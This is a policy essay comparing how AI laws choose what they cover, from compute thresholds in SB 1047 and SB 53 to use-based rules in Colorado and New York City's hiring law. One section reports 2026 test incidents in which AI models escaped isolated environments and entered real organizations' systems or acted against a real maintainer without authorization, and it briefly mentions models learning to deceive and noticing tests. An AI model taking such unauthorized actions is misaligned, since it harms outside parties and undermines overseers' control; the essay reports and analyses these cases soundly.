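Newsom warned in his veto message that smaller, specialized models might prove at least as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. Later evidence supports part of this claim. General-purpose models trained with a small fraction of 10^26 operations have matched models that probably took more than 10^26, usually some months later. Specialized biology models need even less compute, although it is unclear how dangerous they are. This evidence counts against compute thresholds less than it seems to, because the more careful defenders of thresholds wanted them only as a way to choose which models to examine.

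### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds by linking training compute to risk through a series of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data such as the next word in a text. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. A more capable model can help with more dangerous projects, and more people rely on it, so its failures matter more.

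Researchers have measured the first correlation repeatedly and call the results scaling laws. The others are looser. Some abilities seem to appear in jumps, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

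The practical advantages of a compute threshold are easier to defend. A developer can estimate compute from the planned size of the model and its training data, so a law can require security measures before training starts. A cloud provider can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code. A developer might avoid a rule based on test scores by making its model do worse on one test, but using less compute with the same methods makes the whole model worse and presumably less dangerous. Because ten times the compute costs about ten times as much, a high threshold leaves out startups and universities.

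Newsom wanted regulators to look at a system's "actual risks" instead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agreed that a limit on risk itself would be best in theory. US aviation has such a limit, under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. But they judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be decisive. They recommended using compute to select models for scrutiny, then testing what those models can do to decide which safeguards they need. A practical problem with Newsom's standard is that the state would have to examine a model before anyone knew whether the law covered it.

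Heim and Koessler also thought that a developer should be able to drop precautions once tests show they are unnecessary. Similarly, the EU's AI Act lets a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations argue that the model poses no systemic risk. After the June amendments, SB 1047 no longer offered such an option, and it imposed more duties than Heim and Koessler thought a compute threshold alone could justify.

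They also wrote that most AI rules should not depend on training compute, and that lawmakers should address discrimination in areas such as hiring and education partly through rules on applications. They agreed with the drafters of Colorado's law on that point.

### More capability from less training

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticized these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, which she last revised in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the assembly. She argued that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute, and that any fixed threshold might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant problems but had not considered carefully enough what thresholds were for. They expected the connection between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

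The link between training compute and capability weakened fairly quickly. Around September 2024, the month of the veto, researchers developed new methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that these methods could deliver the same performance with about a tenth of the compute for pre-training, the long first stage of training on general data. In its rough example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training (the training that follows pre-training) matched one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind of post-training. SB 1047's cost threshold fell between those two totals.

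OpenAI relied on such methods for GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute, which it labeled speculative, was 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, SB 1047 would not have covered GPT-5, even though OpenAI was one of the companies the bill was meant for. Epoch expected GPT-6 to need much more compute, so the drop may have been temporary.

These estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI thought it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more training compute than GPT-5, but its mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI knows the true numbers, but outsiders can't be sure whether either model passed 10^26.

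In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) treated Hooker's objection as a drafting problem. They looked for ways to build a more capable model without crossing the thresholds in Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, and suggested fixes for the executive order and the AI Act. The table converts their suggestions to a threshold of 10^26 operations.

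| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning of a model below the threshold | None, but it splits the compute into two stages | Count fine-tuning that exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Training a new model with the help of an old one | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if the old one was above the threshold, or lower the threshold to 10^25 |
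| Enlarging a trained model and training the added parts | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25 |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer | About 100 times | Add the equivalent amount to the training compute |

SB 1047 had the first gap because it counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already covered. A company could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, given it another 9 × 10^25 operations of general training, and argued that neither stage passed a threshold. A court might have treated the two stages as one training run, but the bill did not require it to.

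The 15 percent figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos took a 2 percent fall in loss as the smallest improvement that they could confidently tell from chance. The compute must then grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 percent, which they rounded up. This is a sensible way to separate ordinary fine-tuning from continued training under another name. It would miss some cheap improvements, though. They cited one fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

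The second technique includes distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Orca learned this way from ChatGPT and GPT-4, with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. A tenfold saving is the high end for general purposes, and in other experiments the best distilled models saved 60 percent. A company could also keep the teacher secret and sell only the student. SB 1047 would still have covered a large enough teacher, because the bill's duties began before training. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the bill's category of derivatives could have included the student too. That seems doubtful, since a derivative had to be a copy of a covered model and a student has its own weights.

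The last technique uses more computing after training. On one coding benchmark, using 1,000 times as much computing per problem to generate many answers improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute would have. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat a model trained with 10^24 operations and run at 1,000 times the usual computing per answer as if it had taken 10^26 operations to train. They noted that developers might find this technique uneconomical because every request costs more. That expense would probably deter a company with millions of users more than a criminal who needs one working cyberattack. A developer that publishes its model's weights also cannot know in advance how much computing other people will use for each answer.

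None of these fixes would have improved SB 1047 much unless the legislature had also changed the $100 million condition. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million.

### Specialized biology models

Biden's executive order had a second compute threshold, of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The protein model ESM3 was trained with 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times that threshold. SB 1047's drafters adopted the order's general threshold but not the biological one. Newsom was therefore right that the bill left out specialized models, but lawmakers could have covered some of them with another model-based rule, without regulating uses.

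It's less clear that a biological threshold would have worked. Heim and Koessler noted that specialized biology tools generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to be useful might cover a great many developers. Researchers had also not established that these tools improve predictably with compute, and data quality seemed to matter much more. Epoch's mid-2025 search found no publicly disclosed biology model above even 10^25 operations.

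If training compute poorly predicts how capable a biology model is, it predicts danger even less well. Newsom wrote only that small, specialized models "may" prove as dangerous as large ones, and there is little evidence either way for biology models in this debate.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

Within four months of SB 1047's veto, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek made the problem with general-purpose models hard to ignore. DeepSeek released V3, a language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further, in January 2025.

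Epoch AI put V3's training at about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of SB 1047's compute threshold. It assumed that each of DeepSeek's chips could perform 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second and estimated that the training run used about 23 percent of that capacity. The cost follows from these figures:

3 × 10^24 ÷ (0.23 × 1.5 × 10^15) ≈ 8.7 × 10^9 chip-seconds,

which is about 2.4 million chip-hours, or $4.8 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's own technical report gave about $5.6 million at the same hourly price. Either way, V3 cost roughly a twentieth of the $100 million that SB 1047 required.

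Epoch estimates the training compute of the updated R1 of May 2025 at 4.0 × 10^24 operations, 4 percent of the threshold. SB 1047's lower thresholds for fine-tuning would not have applied, because V3 was not a covered model. DeepSeek would have had no developer duties for either model, even if California could have enforced the bill against it.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were both much better than their compute would suggest. Meta's Llama 3 70B took around twice as much compute as V3 but did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch attributed the gap to improvements in V3's design. The updated R1 scored 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released six days earlier, scored 143, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch's speculative estimate of the training compute for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, about 37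 times as much as for R1. If that is right, and Opus 4 also met the cost condition, SB 1047 would have covered Opus 4 but not R1.

But R1 was not the best model of its day. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147 on the index. The index also measures general ability, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone attack a power grid. The $5.6 million figure left out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so a company starting from nothing could not have built V3 for that amount. DeepSeek's case is good evidence that developers can reach a given level of ability while staying far below SB 1047's thresholds, but not that they can reach it first on a small budget.

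### Models above the threshold and close behind it

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch's mid-2025 list contained 33 models above 10^25, but only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

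The projection is hard to check because Epoch's table from May 2026 gives no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the leading models at that time. SB 1047 would also have covered fewer models than projected because of its $100 million cost condition. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and cited a finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a model trained at the end of 2026 would need about 3 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million.

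According to Epoch's May 2026 analysis, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. An open-weight model can catch up to a closed one with far less training compute. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, about six and a half months after xAI released Grok 4. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's index and Grok 147, but Epoch estimated that training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi and, speculatively, 5.0 × 10^26 for Grok, or 86 times as many.

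For cyberattacks, which were among SB 1047's critical harms, the gap is somewhat wider. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute had found the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

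A model can be half a year behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch estimated that the earlier GLM-4.7 took 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train, so Z.ai would have had to use more than twenty times as much compute on a successor to reach SB 1047's compute threshold.

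Even so, the strongest models have kept coming from the companies that spend the most. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. A threshold that misses capable models can therefore still be useful. If a dangerous new ability appears first in the models of a few big spenders, testing those models gives everyone else some months to prepare, for example by fixing software, before a similar model is free to download.

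Newsom's remark about a "false sense of security" is fair if the public expected SB 1047 to keep dangerous models out of circulation, but much less fair if the bill is judged as an early warning system. The example of GPT-5 suggests that even an early warning system could have missed a leading model, and the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations gave the state no way to cover a model trained with less compute.

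### Regulating the company instead of the model

Among the developers that use the most training compute, more compute doesn't reliably produce a better model. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, slightly above Grok 4, with perhaps an eighth of the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quoted Josh You, an Epoch analyst, who believes OpenAI considered its large GPT-4.5 model worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

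Dean Ball, the policy writer who had approved of the veto, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, proposed regulating large AI developers as companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A developer's duties would depend on a fact about its business, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, rather than on whether one of its models passed a threshold. The duties could then apply to the company's work more broadly, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally.

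Developers' spending supports this idea. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that most spending on R&D compute goes to things other than the final training runs that SB 1047 would have measured. By Epoch's rough estimate, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, when it released a flagship model with a smaller final training run than its predecessor's. OpenAI would therefore have seemed to need less oversight in 2025 if judged by its flagship's training compute, but more if judged by its research spending. A company also can't escape a spending test by distilling its models or by moving compute from training to answering questions, since it still has to pay for the computing.

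An entity-based rule would spare startups more reliably than a compute threshold, which could come to cover small companies as chips get cheaper. California's SB 53 later adopted part of this approach by combining a compute threshold with a revenue test.

But a high spending threshold would not address the small-model objection. It would leave out a biology startup, and probably several developers of capable open-weight models. It could also miss a company whose spending is still growing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so a threshold of $1 billion a year would have excluded it then. Its compute spending has since grown to almost that much every ten days.

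## What rules on use reach and what they miss

A law that selected companies by their spending still wouldn't account for how customers use a model, which was Newsom's other main complaint about SB 1047. His reasoning works well for harms such as biased hiring, where the state can identify the business that makes the harmful decision, but less well for cyberattacks and weapons. New York City's law on hiring tools is evidence that rules on use can be hard to enforce even in hiring, the area that suits them best.

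### Why the setting matters

The best-known argument for looking at deployment is *AI safety is not a model property*, by Princeton University researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argued that in most cases nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples was phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. A phishing email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click a link, and a manager could send the same text. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows the model. Making a model refuse to write phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse to write any emails.

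They made the same point about biological weapons and disinformation. Someone growing a pathogen would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help them would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, used the argument that safety is not a model property against SB 1047 after the bill first passed the state senate. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, compared a model to an electric motor, which a manufacturer can put into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. An inspector can't tell whether the blender is safe by examining the motor. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, Ng wrote, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He wanted lawmakers to regulate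 applications, for example in health care, rather than the technology. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, cited the same idea when he defended rules on uses after the veto, although he acknowledged that they could be far more onerous.

Discrimination in hiring fits the argument well. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply for the manager's job at the Denver hotel, and the résumé-ranking tool gives its ten highest scores to seven men and three women. If the hotel interviews those ten, it selects 4.7 percent of the men and 2 percent of the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.43. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and justifies a closer look. With only ten interviews, though, the gap could easily be due to chance.

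Another hotel might receive the same applications and scores but use the scores only to remove the bottom half of the list. If the top half contains 78 men and 72 women, the impact ratio is 72 ÷ 78, or 0.92. The two hotels have the same model, tool and scores, but only the first hotel's ratio would worry a lawyer.

The company that trained the model knows neither number. Each hotel can calculate its own and then interview more people, have someone read the rejected résumés, or stop using the tool. A law that regulates the hotel therefore puts duties on the party that has the information and can act on it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 is a good one for this kind of harm.

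Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about misuse, and they thought its argument applied "less strongly" to problems such as bias. They wanted better defenses where attacks arrive, such as email scanners, and did not conclude that lawmakers should copy Colorado. They also wanted outside testers to give early warning of what attackers could do with the latest models, and anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. The last two ideas would fit into a law on developers at least as easily as into one on employers and lenders.

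### Users who ignore the rules

Even if the harm in a phishing email depends on its setting, a rule for deployers might not prevent it, because the person who knows the link is a trap is the one who set it, and fraud is already illegal. A use-based law adds most when the user is a business, like the hotel, that the state can find and that would rather comply than pay a fine. The state probably can't find a person planning to attack a power grid or deter them with a fine.

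In his response to the veto of SB 1047, Mowshowitz argued that people can put a sufficiently general model to any use, and that a company has very little control over those uses once it releases the model to the public, and none if it has published the weights. He thought the ability to cause a catastrophe was plainly a property of the model, and that only its developer could prevent one without massive intrusions elsewhere. He scorned a proposal, which he attributed to Lee, to require safety of models with restricted access but not of models that anyone could download and modify.

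Later cases support Mowshowitz's view of who can stop malicious users. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had thwarted what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A duty to assess the impact of their own AI systems would hardly have restrained the people behind these operations.

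Narayanan and Kapoor had expected companies to be fairly good at this kind of detection. They called it far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone. Whoever runs the model can do this monitoring, so it is neither a property of the model nor a rule for its users, and it doesn't work on a copy that someone has downloaded. In 2024 they also judged that open models added little to the cybersecurity risk from automated discovery of software flaws. That judgment is hard to maintain now that an open-weight model has turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

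Ng's comparison has limits too. An AI company can train a model to refuse some requests, but a motor maker can't build a motor that won't work in a bomb. Ng was right that users often get around this training and can remove it from open models. But governments also control some materials, such as enriched uranium, before anyone has used them harmfully, because a response afterward would come too late. The tests that SB 1047 required would have helped to show whether a particular model was more like the motor or the uranium. Ng was also criticizing an earlier draft of the bill. The final version required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

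*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This seems right, but a legislature must still decide who should have which duty for each harm.

Some dangers may also arise before a model has any customers. In their paper on regulating AI companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of a model that learns during training to deceive people. A business that later pays for access to the model has little chance of detecting this and might itself be deceived, so requiring it to use AI responsibly would not help much.

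### Models that entered real systems during tests

Several incidents in 2026 happened before any ordinary use. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had used AI agents to search 141,000 test transcripts for such cases. The agents missed a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more.

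In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that Claude had wrongly believed it was in a simulation. Testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

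A separate incident occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorized actions against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

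These incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In Anthropic's cases the models had false information about their setting, and a correctly configured test would have kept them away from real systems. But the setting does not explain everything. The UK institute replayed its scenario with some details changed and published the results in October. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less. The model therefore mattered a good deal, even though its testers controlled the setting. (The newer models also remarked more often that they were in a test, which may account for some of the improvement.)

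Colorado's 2024 law would not have applied to any of this, because nobody was deciding about a person's job or loan. Adding power plants or hospitals to the law's list of regulated uses wouldn't have changed that, because the models entered the systems of organizations that were not using those models.

SB 1047 would have come closer to covering these incidents, if the models exceeded both of its thresholds. Its 72-hour reporting duty would have covered models acting on their own in ways no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls. The UK incident seems to fit the first category. Anthropic's four are harder to classify because the testers had asked for a cyberattack, though on simulated targets. Mistakenly connecting a model without safeguards to the internet looks more like a failure of controls.

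Each event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. A developer could argue that entering a few organizations' systems falls far short of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and that the incidents revealed a risk without adding to it. The attorney general could answer that a model attacking real targets without its usual safeguards obviously adds to the risk. The bill's wording does not settle this. Even if the duty applied, the 72 hours would have started only once the developer learned of the incident, and Anthropic's first search missed one of the incidents.

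The bill's duties before release would have done little to prevent accidents during tests, because they did not restrict evaluation. That makes sense, since a company can't discover that a model is dangerous without testing it, but it meant that only the duties that began before training applied during tests. A good safety protocol would have explained how to isolate a test from the internet, but the bill did not specify how. The bill might even have led to more such tests, because it required developers to test for cyberattacks.

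The incidents would have mattered more when the developer decided whether to release the model. If it knew the model had attacked real systems, it would have had to consider that in judging whether release posed an unreasonable risk. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, many companies had promised to test their models before release, but no law required them to (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

### How far a rule on use can spread

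Dean Ball, who had welcomed the veto, was also wary of rules on use. In Hyperdimensional, he warned that terms like "high stakes" tend to expand until they cover practically everything valuable. His example was "critical infrastructure", which in American policy includes casinos and ballparks as well as power plants and highways.

Ball and Ramakrishnan later examined Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill with the same basic approach as Colorado's law. It would have required companies that developed, distributed or used AI, apart from small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments. These requirements covered any system whose decisions could materially affect access to things like jobs, banking or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that such paperwork might be reasonable for an insurer that uses AI to decide claims. But the bill's definition of a decision also seemed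 to include small choices on the way to a larger one. An employer that advertises a job on social media relies on an algorithm to choose who sees the advertisement, so it might have needed an impact assessment just to post the job. They thought using a language model to help write the job description might also have required one.

The job description is a stretch, but the advertisement is a harder case than they suggest. An algorithm that shows warehouse jobs mostly to men affects who gets a chance to apply. A law that excludes such targeting misses a possible source of discrimination, but including it could extend the law to most sizable employers that advertise online.

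Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten US companies develop frontier AI. A rule on use applies to many more firms, and it may require them to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected some firms to avoid AI as a result, and others to let only senior managers decide how to use it. That would slow the experimentation through which a general-purpose technology spreads. This is a reasonable worry about broad laws like HB 1709, but lawmakers can write a much narrower rule on use.

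### New York City's law on hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers only automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. It took effect in July 2023, after two delays. An employer must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The law doesn't prohibit the use of a tool with bad ratios. The audit doesn't have to include age, so a tool that marks down older applicants could still get excellent results.

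New York City's hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways a tool can meet this test under the city's rules: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Colorado's 2024 test was much easier to meet. A recruiter who treated a score as one of six equal considerations would have been using a high-risk system in Colorado, but New York's law would not cover the same tool.

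For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students in the fall of 2023 to look for the audits and notices. The students searched the websites of 391 employers and the employers' profiles on two job sites. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. Students could spend up to 30 minutes on each employer and did not submit applications. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

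| Employers | Number | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' understanding of the law. The other 380 did not necessarily break it. Some may not have used hiring tools, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied. Others may have used a tool but decided that they gave its scores too little weight for the law to apply. When the researchers found no audit, they could not tell whether the employer was breaking the law or was outside it, an uncertainty they called "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

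The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below that threshold. Several knew of clients that had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. The city can fine it at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for one continuing violation, while publishing the result might help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. The researchers couldn't prove that employers had withheld bad audits for this reason, but their findings are what one would expect if many had.

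Audits were still scarce a year later. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public ones up to November 2024. The law may have had more effect on employers that published nothing. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), some employers stopped using hiring tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants were better off is unknown, because employers don't have to publish impact ratios for recruiters who work without a tool.

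### When employers judge their own coverage

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32, according to DLA Piper. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. The department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

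Better reviews of published audits would fix only part of the problem. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it publishes no audit for the department to review. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article on the Cornell study, says that the law essentially leaves this decision to companies. The city has relied on complaints to find violations, but rejected applicants can complain only if they know about the tool. The employers most likely to be breaking the law are those that send no notice. Even applicants who know about the tool can't see how much weight the recruiter gave its score.

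The Cornell researchers recommended covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the output. An inspector could check this by looking at the software, without working out what a recruiter was thinking. But the law would then cover a hotel whose recruiter never opens the scores, and employers would lose one reason to rely less on such tools. Coverage would also depend more on the system and less on its use.

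Colorado's 2024 law would have had a milder version of the same problem. Its broader test would have left an employer less room to argue that its tool wasn't covered. New York put duties only on employers and employment agencies, but Colorado also required developers to publish a statement about their high-risk systems, so an investigator there could have learned which products to ask about. Each employer would still have decided for itself whether its recruiters used the scores.

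Developers would have judged their own coverage under SB 1047 too, because the bill relied on their assessments of what a training run would cost. But the attorney general could have questioned a handful of developers one by one, and the operators of large computing clusters would have had their own records of customers' biggest training runs. New York City has far too many employers to question individually, and no outside company keeps a record of how much a recruiter relied on a score.

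## How each state redrew its coverage rule

Both states rewrote their coverage rules after 2024, but each kept its basic approach. California's SB 53 still selects models by training compute, but it reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. Colorado's SB 26-189 still depends on how a business uses a system, but it requires much less of the businesses it covers. California also has new rules on automated decisions under its privacy law.

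### What California's experts said about thresholds

Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, the experts Newsom had named on the day of the veto, led a working group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025. One chapter dealt with how lawmakers should decide which developers a law covers. It described four things that a threshold could measure:

- a fact about the company, such as its number of employees;
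- the cost of building the model, including training compute;
- the model's results on tests, for instance at finding flaws in software;
- the model's impact, such as how many businesses use it.

The group advised legislatures to choose the measure that fits the law's purpose. A legislature worried about cyberattacks could test models for hacking ability, and one that wanted to protect startups could use headcount or revenue. The measure also has to be practical. A developer can estimate compute before training, but test results exist only after training and user numbers only after release. Outsiders should also be able to check whether a company is over the threshold. The group cited the Cornell research on New York City's hiring law as a warning of what can happen when companies alone decide whether a law covers them.

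The group advised against using training compute alone and thought it might work best as an easy first filter, as Heim and Koessler had argued. It also advised against generic measures of company size. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by headcount, while a large company in another industry might fall under the law just for trying out AI. LawAI, which commented on the group's draft, agreed that compute thresholds combined with other measures were better than company-level ones for now, but expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete.

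The group came closest to Newsom's deployment objection when it discussed impact. It thought thresholds based on impact were promising, and mentioned models built into high-stakes systems for hiring or deciding on benefits. Such thresholds are difficult to apply because a developer may not know how people use its model, especially once it has published the weights. Some of the 60 or more responses to the draft called for rules on particular uses. The group classed these as outside its scope, which it had based on its reading of Newsom's request. The experts he chose evidently did not think he had asked them to design a law like Colorado's.

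The group recommended that California be able to change what its threshold measures as well as the number, and pointed to the EU's AI Act. That act has a compute threshold, but the regulator can also consider other facts, such as test results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to risky models below the threshold.

### SB 53's compute and revenue tests

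The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A company that trains a frontier model, or starts a training run intended to produce one, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

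Training cost no longer matters under SB 53. The law covers the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example even at $1 per chip-hour, a price at which SB 1047 would not have covered it. SB 53 will cover more models as computing gets cheaper, whereas SB 1047 would have exempted more of them. SB 53 instead protects small companies through its revenue test, which spares them the heavier duties.

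Under SB 53, the compute total also includes fine-tuning and other later training that a developer applies to an existing model. This closes a gap in SB 1047 that might have let a company stay below the threshold by splitting its training into two stages.

The new definition is narrower in two other respects. A protein model trained only on biological data is probably not a foundation model, so SB 53 would not cover it however much compute its training used. SB 53 also has no lower threshold for companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Such a company becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

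Earlier versions of the bill covered more. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the revenue threshold was once $100 million, and the bill covered some foundation models below the compute threshold. The attorney general could also have adjusted the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Amendments meant to address opposition removed these provisions, along with independent audits that would have started in 2030.

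The revenue test can miss a company that trains a frontier model before it sells anything. A new company might raise $3 billion from investors and spend $500 million of it on one training run. Without revenue, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. The research spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would cover it. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model, so the working group's opposite worry, about covering big companies in other industries, doesn't arise.

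### Lighter duties for the developers it covers

The table shows how SB 53 divides its duties.

| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million in revenue or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it yearly |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as release date and intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role |
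| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel |
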